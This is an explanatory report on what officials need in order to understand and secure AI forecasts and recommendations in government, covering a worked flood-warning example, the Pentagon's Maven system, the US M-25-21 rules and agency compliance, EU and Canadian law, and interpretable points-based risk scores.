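# Explainability and security requirements for AI decision support in high-stakes government use

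## AI forecasts and recommendations in government

Governments use software to estimate what is likely to happen and to advise officials on what to do about it. Weather services run models that predict storms, and military headquarters use programs that find possible targets and rank the weapons that could hit them. Such software counts as decision support if it informs a decision that an official formally makes, such as ordering an evacuation or refusing a benefit claim.

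Decision support produces forecasts and recommendations. A forecast estimates how likely an event is or how large a quantity will be. A recommendation is advice to take a particular action, based on a forecast and a view of the action's aims and drawbacks. An official can therefore accept a forecast but reject the recommendation based on it. For example, an official may agree that a river is likely to flood but think the drawbacks of evacuating a town outweigh the risk.

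Officials must understand an AI system's advice well enough to know when to doubt it. The system must also prevent unauthorized people from reading or changing its data or shutting it down. These requirements depend on each other. For example, a clear explanation of a forecast is of little use if someone has altered the measurements it is based on.

### A flood warning, from gauge to record

In a hypothetical river district, a town sits on low ground. One evening, a model uses recent rainfall and the water level at a river gauge to estimate a 0.70 chance that the district will flood within 24 hours. The software recommends evacuation, and a duty official has to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

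A recommendation to evacuate depends on the harm that evacuation and flooding would each cause, as well as on the 0.70 probability of a flood. Suppose an evacuation causes 2 units of harm whether or not the flood comes, a flood that finds people at home causes 10, and evacuation prevents all of the flood's harm. The expected harm of staying is then 0.70 × 10 = 7, against 2 for leaving. In general, if evacuation causes harm C and the flood causes harm L, leaving is better whenever the probability of a flood exceeds C/L, which here is 0.20. If there is also a hospital whose patients might die in the move, so that evacuation causes 8 units of harm, the threshold rises to 0.80 and the same forecast leads to advice to stay. An official who sees only the word "evacuate" cannot tell whether the model gave a flood a high probability or somebody set the harm of evacuation very low.

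The advice can go wrong at every stage of its passage to the official and into the files:

- **Data.** A gauge can stick, a feed can run hours late, and an intruder can send false readings. All of these produce numbers that look normal on a screen. The defence is provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what anyone did to it.
- **Model.** The model learned from past floods. Anyone who corrupts those examples, or swaps the model file, changes every later forecast. Even an untouched model may be too large for a person to follow.
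- **Output.** A display that turns 0.70 into "high risk" hides the difference between 0.70 and 0.95. An attacker who controls the display can leave the model alone.
- **Official.** The official may read 0.70 as the share of the district that will be under water. It means that, if the model's probabilities are sound, about seven in ten such forecasts end in a flood. Following the system when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance.
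- **Decision.** The official may know that the only bridge is closed, which the model does not take into account. If nobody writes that reason down, a later reader cannot separate the official's judgement from the software's advice.
- **Record.** An audit record holds the inputs, model version, output, user and decision. A log with only the final recommendation does not let anyone rebuild the case, and a log that its users can edit proves little.

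Security engineers sort attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the data, the model and the advice can read them. Integrity means that nobody can change data, models or outputs without permission, or without someone noticing. Availability means that authorised users can reach the system and its data when they need them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats an AI system as secure if it maintains all three against unauthorised access and use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) also lists common security concerns for AI: data poisoning (corrupting the training data), adversarial examples (inputs built to make a model err), and the theft of models or training data.

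The importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability varies with the case. A flood office has little need to keep river levels secret if they are already public, but it may also hold a list of residents who cannot walk. During a storm, it most needs accurate river readings and a working connection.

### Four kinds of tool

A **risk score** estimates the chance that a particular person or case will involve some later event, such as a new offence or a false claim. Unlike a weather forecast, it concerns someone who can object to it. The First Step Act, a US law of 2018, requires an assessment of every federal prisoner's risk of reoffending. The Bureau of Prisons does this with a points-based tool, PATTERN, and the result affects the credit a prisoner can earn towards leaving prison early. Courts have also used algorithms to assess whether a defendant may be arrested again. Phillips,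 Hahn and colleagues (2021) warn in a NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that an inaccurate explanation of such a score could lead to a miscarriage of justice.

An **event forecast** concerns whether something will happen in the world. In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three AI-driven global weather models into operation. According to NOAA, they deliver forecasts faster and give better guidance on the tracks of tropical cyclones. The first model produces a single forecast. The second produces an ensemble of 31 slightly different forecasts, which gives decision-makers "a range of possibilities", according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. If 70% of an ensemble's runs predict that a river will flood, the raw estimate of the flood's probability is 0.70. The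 third model combines the 31 AI runs with 31 runs of NOAA's older physics-based ensemble. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that this combined ensemble outperforms both of its parts on most measures, though NOAA is still working on the combined ensemble's forecasts of hurricane intensity.

**Systems that rank or propose options** use predictions to suggest actions. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System has an algorithm that proposes and ranks the forces available for a given strike, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Such a ranking depends on value judgements, because someone had to decide how much an hour's delay counts against a longer flight.

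**Language models that write assessments** turn documents or data into prose. Maven is again the current example. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and that they can find patterns across thousands of detections. Maven used Anthropic's Claude for these functions in the war with Iran. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which obliges vendors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. CSIS found it unclear which company's model would replace it. Changing the model can alter the written advice without changing the interface, which is one reason to keep the model version in the audit record. A written assessment also combines many claims and provides no single number to test against events.

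A single product can combine several kinds. The flood warning is an event forecast with a proposed action attached.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir joined shortly afterwards and remains the main contractor. CSIS based its account of Maven on official demonstrations, press reports, Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documents, so much of what outsiders know about the system comes from the people who build or buy it.

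The platform combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target. Human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a target, see which forces are near enough to strike it, and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen.

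Officers used to do this work across several programs. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of them, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The old arrangement was slow, and people spent most of their time collecting data, but each manual transfer gave someone a chance to look at the data again. On a single platform, a wrong entry in one feed can reach a strike option with fewer such chances.

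James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Stanley said that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign. That averages about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target.

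The other public measures also concern speed and staffing. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement. Its figures support the claim about speed, but they include no rate of wrong identifications, which an outsider would want after the strike at Minab in Iran.

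Maven's uses now extend beyond targeting to logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting data, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). From 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers, on the networks they may already use, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, so contractors help run a system that holds government secrets. The Pentagon office that oversees Maven has become the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's order, and experts have urged it to publish the kind of information its predecessor did, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

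### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and justification

Those experts are asking for transparency, the extent to which people can get information about a system and its outputs. Officials often use the word as if it also covered understanding. Avoiding that confusion requires three other terms.

A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. An explanation is given to someone, and Phillips and colleagues define it as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. A justification gives reasons for thinking that a decision was right, given the available facts, the law and the policy's aims. Documents use these terms differently. NIST, for instance, uses "transparency" for what happened, "explainability" for how it happened, and "interpretability" for why it happened and what the output means to its user.

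Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, which Google now lists as WeatherNext Graph, is more open to inspection than most AI systems in government. Anyone can download its code and its trained weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. NOAA downloaded the model, then retrained and adjusted it with the agency's own data. Frolov, Wang and colleagues describe this work in *NOAA’s Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*. The same project produced NOAA's operational AI models.

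Nobody can fully explain why GraphCast produces a particular forecast. The model has 36.7 million weights. It converts weather data into long lists of numbers, updates them in 16 steps and converts the result into a forecast. No single number on those lists stands for temperature or wind. A reader with the code can check every multiplication and still not know why the model forecasts heavy rain over one valley. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, write that there is "little understanding" of how such models turn their inputs into a forecast.

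Researchers have begun to study how AI weather models produce their forecasts. Beylich and colleagues trained a translation step that turns a model's internal numbers at each stage back into weather maps. In GraphCast and two other models, the broad pattern formed in the early stages and the finer detail later. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports recognisable features inside GraphCast, including one for tropical cyclones. When the researchers altered that feature, the forecast changed in a way that was consistent with physics. These findings help explain how the models work, but they would not yet give a duty forecaster the reasons for a particular rainfall forecast.

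The forecaster can still justify using the model by its record of results. In the tests that Frolov and colleagues describe, two versions of GraphCast predicted the tracks of Atlantic cyclones better than NOAA's main physics-based model, but both underpredicted the storms' intensity relative to it. These results are a good reason to use the model for a storm's track and other sources for its intensity, and the forecaster can decide this without knowing how the model works internally.

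Conversely, a benefits office could use a simple rule that adds points for a claimant's postcode and keep it secret from the public. Its staff could explain every step of the calculation, but the refusals it led to might have no justification.

### What makes an explanation adequate

Phillips and colleagues set out four principles for systems that must be explainable. The Explanation principle requires only that a system supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, so even a false or unreadable explanation would satisfy it. The Meaningful principle requires that the intended audience can understand the explanation. Explanation Accuracy requires that the explanation be faithful, meaning that it correctly reflects how the system reached its output. Knowledge Limits requires that a system operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough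 in its answer.

The accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. The flood model might forecast a flood correctly while its display attributes the forecast to rainfall when it was based on the gauge. The official would respond correctly that night but would wrongly trust the model on the next dry day when the gauge was faulty. Accurate explanations are also harder to make meaningful, because a complete account of a large model is useless to most readers and a short one leaves things out.

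The NIST report illustrates knowledge limits with a system that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, the system should report that it finds no bird. Given a blurred picture of a bird, it should indicate that the image is too poor to identify the species. A flood model needs the same two responses, the first for rainfall heavier than anything in its training data and the second for a gauge that has stopped sending data. The principles set no passing threshold, and in 2021 researchers were still working out how to measure explanation accuracy.

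The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *What goes into an explanation?* that the primary aim of an explanation is to justify a particular result to the individual it affects, and it distinguishes six types of explanation. The guidance is written for decisions about individuals, so it fits a refused benefit more directly than an order to a whole district, but the six types apply to both.

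| Type | What it covers | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Rain and a high gauge gave 0.70, above the threshold of 0.20 |
| Responsibility | Who develops, manages and uses the system, and whom to ask for a human review | The supplier, the flood office and a contact for complaints |
| Data | What data went into the decision, and what data trained the model | The two readings with their times, and the past floods used in training |
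| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment | Whether the model misses more floods in streets far from the gauge |
| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | How often forecasts near 0.70 came true, and what happens if the gauge fails |
| Impact | Effects on the individual and on society | What evacuation does to patients, workers and empty homes |

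Each type of explanation has a process side, which shows that the organisation designed and ran the system properly, and an outcome side, which explains the specific decision. Even if the flood office had excellent procedures, it would still need to explain to the town the decision it made that evening.

### Who needs which explanation

A minister who has to approve the evacuation may have only five minutes, too little time to go through a chart of the model's internal workings. A short explanation is more useful. It should state that the chance is 0.70, that the main reason is the water level, that evacuation makes sense at anything above 0.20, and that this threshold assumes the hospital can move its patients safely. The last point matters most, because how to weigh the harms and expense of evacuation is a political judgement, which the minister is entitled to change.

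The analyst who briefs the minister needs far more detail before the briefing, such as when the gauge last reported, whether the forecast holds up without it, and how the model has done in similar storms. A fixed display cannot cover every such question, so the analyst wants a system that can answer them. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its own output. Language models now converse fluently, which makes it more pressing to know whether their answers are faithful.

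An auditor who reviews the events months later, and was not there on the night, relies most on the process side of the table, which covers who approved the model, what tests it passed, which version was running, and whether anyone has changed the log since. The auditor also compares many cases and may find that the model misses floods in one part of the district, a pattern that no explanation of a single forecast would reveal.

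Residents first need to know what to do. Phillips and colleagues discuss the US National Weather Service alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which combines an instruction with a very brief explanation. They judge the brevity appropriate because a wide audience has to understand the alert and move quickly. They add that a little more information may help with people who ignore warnings after earlier false alarms.

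Residents whose shops stood empty for three days because of a predicted flood that never came may later want to know why, and those whose benefit claims an official refused because of a score will want to contest the decision. According to the ICO, people in that position should learn what data about them the system used, how the human decision-maker took its output into account, whom to contact for a review by a person, and what that reviewer will consider.

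## What the rules require of high-impact AI

Whether those people can insist on an answer depends on which government made the decision. For US civilian agencies the main rules are in Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21. Russell Vought signed it on 3 April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and kept many of its safeguards. Since September 2026 US agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", a change that leaves existing legal definitions alone for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*

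### The "principal basis" test

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following: civil rights and privacy; access to things like housing, credit and jobs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; or strategic assets such as classified information.

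The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include safety-critical functions of emergency services, police risk assessments of individuals, crime forecasts, decisions on federal benefits, and the screening of job applicants. To rebut the presumption, an official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing that the particular use doesn't meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse that determination at any time.

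If a federal agency ran the flood model, it would probably count as high-impact. The forecast concerns public safety, emergency services are on the list, and the duty official has little besides the model's 0.70 to justify evacuating a town. The official's signature on the evacuation order would not exempt the model, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

### The minimum practices

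The rules require seven practices for high-impact uses. The right-hand column below shows how much each one helps someone understand why the system gave its advice.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Help towards an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world outcomes and plan for the risks | Evidence of performance; an agency without access to the code or data may test from outside |
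| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, get an independent internal review, and have someone sign to accept the risk | The reasons for adopting the system, and a name |
| Monitoring | Look for harm, security problems and changes after launch | Traceability, "where possible" |
| Training | Train operators to interpret the output and act on it | An official who can read the output correctly |
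| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe | No set content |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Someone to ask, but no rule on what the answer must contain |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | None directly |

None of the requirements for high-impact AI specifically calls for explanations. The only passage on explainability comes earlier, in an instruction to update internal policies, which should "aim to advance" models that need less data and computing power and are "inherently more explainable, where possible". That passage covers all of an agency's AI and sets an aim, not a requirement. An agency can therefore buy a model that nobody understands without breaking the rules, provided that it tests and assesses the model, trains its staff and hears appeals.

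The practices mostly produce what the UK regulator would call the process side of an explanation. A claimant who appeals a refusal will reach a human reviewer, but M-25-21 does not require that reviewer to know which inputs most affected the score. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who wants to force an agency to answer needs some other law.

Under the memorandum, agencies should prioritise AI that is safe, secure and resilient, and the risks to manage include deliberate manipulation of a model. The memorandum's definition of AI risk excludes the confidentiality of training data and inputs. That falls under general federal rules on information systems, which also require a system to have formal authorisation before it operates.

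### Stopping, piloting and waiving

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses followed the practices. They must "safely discontinue" any use that does not comply. For a flood office, turning off an unreviewed model in the wet season may put more people at risk than leaving it on.

A chief AI officer may waive a practice for a specific application after a written risk assessment finds that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Suppose an independent review of the flood model will take six weeks and the river will peak in two. The first ground applies if having no forecast is riskier than having an unreviewed one. The second ground is looser because it depends on the agency's operations, and an agency under pressure can describe almost any delay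 as an impediment.

Under the memorandum, the chief AI officer cannot delegate a waiver decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days with the supporting evidence, and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as law and policy allow.

Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. M-25-21 doesn't set a maximum number of users or months. People who interact with a pilot system should be able to opt out when possible, and agencies should still apply the practices where practicable.

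An agency can avoid all of these practices at once by determining that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact. The determination needs no yearly renewal, although the agency must publish a summary of it too. Agencies have made far more of these determinations than they have issued waivers. The 2025 federal inventory contains 110 determinations, compared with 445 uses that agencies accepted as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

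The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since given its chief AI officer a broader waiver power. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, that officer may waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). One prohibition bars improper large-scale monitoring of individuals and improper predictions of their future behaviour. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's own conditions should still bind DHS where they apply. Prohibitions that appear only in the DHS directive are less protected from waivers. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center,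 a legal research institute, expects that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification explaining away a conflict with other policies.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 215 of the 445 high-impact ones, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop calculated that high-impact uses made up 59% of the VA's inventory, 36% of the Justice Department's and 23% of DHS's, but less than 1% of the Department of Health and Human Services' (HHS), which listed two. Differences in the agencies' work explain some of this variation, but it is hard to believe that only two of HHS's 447 AI uses significantly affect people's rights or safety.

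Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required risk information. A blank field may mean that the agency never did the test, or that it did the test but didn't fill in the form. Outsiders can't tell which, so the missing information is a failure of transparency either way.

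After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports responses ranging from full compliance to no answer. The VA completed the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped anything that fell short. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The Energy Department relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. It was also one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, which covered a document-search tool even though the department had already classed that tool as not high-impact. Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and DHS had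 posted no update.

DHS published its update in late July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had mostly filled in the missing risk sections, but that some changes removed information. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had operated a licence-plate tool since September 2025. The new inventory listed it as a pilot without explanation and omitted the safeguard fields, which had previously read "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers and erased the risk information it had already supplied. The Transportation Security Administration, however, raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, though it marked the appeal process as not applicable.

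Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even minimal transparency standards. The licence-plate entry supports their conclusion. The July inventory describes the tool as a pilot, and a reader who had not seen the earlier version would not know that it had been in operation for most of a year.

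### What contracts must secure

An agency can only explain or inspect what its supplier lets it see. Brookings reports that contractors helped build 72% of the deployed systems whose developers agencies disclosed. M-25-21 therefore recommends contract terms that keep the government's rights to its own data, guard against dependence on one vendor, and stop the vendor from training commercial products on agency data without express permission. It also encourages agencies to document a system's limits and where its data came from, to test the system in real-world conditions, and to check that the vendor did not train the model on the test questions.

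A companion memorandum, M-25-22, turns much of this into contract policy. It requires terms that let the agency monitor performance and carry out the minimum practices for high-impact uses, and it favours notice from the vendor before new AI features are added to an existing system. The flood office would want that notice because an unannounced update could change what a 0.70 means. In December 2025, OMB added M-26-04 for language models. It requires vendors to commit to "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Agencies must also obtain basic documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, which is a summary of the model's purpose and performance. A model card helps a buyer choose a model but contains nothing about why the model wrote a particular assessment.

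GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, examined 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department, DHS, the VA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. Some agencies bought software outright, while others paid vendors to supply AI outputs on an ongoing basis. In some cases the vendor introduced AI that the agency had not required, so the agency had not specified in advance what it needed to inspect.

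GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, even though OMB wants agencies to share them. An office that had negotiated good terms on data rights or testing had no regular way to pass them on. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. The 44 contracts and agreements that GAO analysed date from September 2018 to February 2025, before M-25-22 was issued, so they are evidence of the problems it was meant to fix but can't be used to judge whether it works. GSA has since issued AI purchasing terms that agencies can use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

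### The EU and Canadian rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 goes further on both explanation and security. It gives duties to both the providers who develop a high-risk system and the deployers who use it. Its list of high-risk uses overlaps heavily with the American one and includes benefits, policing, migration, hiring and the dispatch of emergency services. A regional flood forecast does not clearly fall under any of its headings, so the river district might get less protection from the EU Act than from M-25-21.

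For systems that qualify, Article 12 requires automatic logging of events throughout the system's life, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. M-25-21 has no equivalent. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must give them instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override the output and stop the system. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems.

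Article 86 comes closest to what a refused claimant wants. A person may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies when the decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the duty is to explain the decision, a benefits office could meet it by describing how its officer used the score and which facts counted against the claim, even if it could not faithfully explain how the model produced the score.

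Most of these duties are not yet in force. Amendments in 2026 postponed the EU's high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. High-risk systems that public authorities are already using when the rules start to apply must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

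Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is narrower in scope and more specific about explanations. It covers federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients, such as people applying for benefits or permits. Departments first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places a system in one of four levels, with higher levels requiring more review and human involvement. When a decision denies someone a benefit or service, the department must give a meaningful explanation. At the higher levels, this explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria, the output and how to interpret it, and the principal factors behind the decision. The directive, too, exempts national security systems.

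### Military and intelligence systems

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for the command and control of military forces. This exclusion covers Maven's work on strikes. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, though the memorandum encourages them to comply. Neither the intelligence agencies nor the Pentagon has to list individual uses in the public inventory.

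The memorandum refers these organisations to other policies, including the Pentagon's directive on *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive's 2023 text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must also have an interface they can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These rules are written for weapons and not for a program that ranks targets for a staff officer, although the officer has the same need to understand the system.

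The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles apply more widely. One of them, "traceable", calls for staff with an appropriate understanding of the technology and for auditable methods and data sources. Britain's Ministry of Defence put a comparable principle into a binding internal directive, JSP 936, in 2024. The people concerned must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and designers must build in the means for them to do so. Unlike M-25-21, the directive requires understanding in its own right, although the word "appropriately" leaves the ministry to decide how much is enough.

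A June 2026 presidential memorandum pressed US national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It called for closer partnerships with AI companies and for protecting frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### An official who read the score

ICE used a "Hurricane Score" to rate how likely people awaiting the outcome of their immigration cases were to abscond, from one (least likely) to five (most likely). It classed the tool as high-impact and retired it in 2026. Suppose an officer using a similar tool sees a five, reads the person's file, orders closer supervision, and records that the score was not the principal basis for the order. Do the safeguards for high-impact AI apply?

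M-25-21 refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have several, and the officer's statement would not settle the matter even if it were true. Agencies have often argued as though only the main reason counted. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS put 46 active uses in the "presumed high-impact but determined not" group in January 2026 and accepted 51 as high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool only produces standardised addresses, which are not a principal basis for decisions about anyone. Even if an address isn't a reason to detain somebody, an incorrect one can send officers to the wrong home.

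The most careful official treatment of the problem is in hiring, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), which sets out the views of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency Kupor directs. The test for whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision is "functional, not formal", so agencies should identify what actually justified the decision. The output is generally not a principal basis if an official reviews the underlying record and would reach the same result from the source documents alone, but it is if the official merely restates the software's reasons. A score that nobody can trace to the adopted criteria and the applicant's answers is likely to be a principal basis even when a human certifies it.

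For the immigration officer, the result of this test depends on what the file records. An order that cites two missed appointments and an abandoned address would pass as the officer's own judgement, but one that cites only "elevated flight risk" would not. The test also gives explainability a legal effect that it does not have in M-25-21 itself, because an agency with a traceable score may avoid the minimum practices, while an agency with an opaque one must follow them. This is a sensible incentive to choose simpler models, but it also removes mandatory testing and monitoring from traceable scores, which can still be wrong.

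Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this result in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Software that summarises a candidate and recommends a rejection can clearly influence who gets the job, yet still fall outside the safeguards. OPM favours a narrow reading because it wants to avoid delay. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and in *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* OPM blames agencies for being "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test is easier to apply, but it would also cover many search and summary tools that do little harm.

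Kupor's test is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe what an officer would have decided without the score. The officer saw the score of five before opening the file, and may have read the missed appointments differently because of it. An agency could check for this effect on a sample of old files. Suppose officers review 100 files with the score hidden and order closer supervision in 30, while comparable officers who see the scores order it in 45. Unless the difference is due to chance, the score changed at least 15 outcomes, whatever reasons the officers wrote down. Kupor's model paperwork provides for agencies to revisit a determination when audits like this one show that human review isn't working.

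The same officer would have less room to argue in Europe. Under Article 6 of the EU Act, a listed use can avoid the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, unless it profiles individuals, as a score for absconding does. The EU's highest court took a similar view of a credit score in *SCHUFA* (2023), a data protection case, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The officer could still dispute the right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers only decisions taken on the basis of the system's output. Canada's directive avoids most of the dispute by defining an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgement, so it would apply once the officer admitted to having read the score.

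## Explaining a risk score

Kupor's hiring test favours scores that staff can trace back to the facts of a case. How they can do that depends on the model. The prison tool PATTERN and the flood model both use structured data, a table in which each row is a case and each column is a named quantity such as age or rainfall. With such data, an agency can choose an interpretable model and let people check the whole calculation, or keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards.

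### Models that a person can follow

A points system adds and subtracts small whole numbers and converts the total into a risk estimate. Criminal justice agencies have used predictive models since the 1920s, according to *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015), and many of their tools work this way. A hand-made tool from 1928 gave people points for being a "recent immigrant".

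That example comes from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also prints a modern points table that an algorithm called RiskSLIM learned from data. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It takes a point away from people aged 40 or over. The formula for the chance of arrest within three years is

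risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

so a score of 0 means 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2. A judge can see that the same record at age 30 would score 1. The judge can also see that the table ignores how serious the latest offence was, and can weigh that separately without counting it twice.

Developers often make such tables by fitting an ordinary statistical model and rounding its weights. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) warns that rounding can damage calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen) in ways that are hard to fix. RiskSLIM avoids the problem by searching directly among tables with whole-number weights.

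A rule list is a short series of if-then statements. The CORELS algorithm looks for the list that minimises

(share of past cases that the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and proves within about ten minutes that no better one exists. Its list for Broward County, Florida, predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. Rudin found this about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use and that needs more than 130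 pieces of information. But a yes-or-no list would not suit the flood office, which needs a probability to compare with a threshold of 0.20 on one night and 0.80 on another.

Additive models are more flexible. They have the form

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

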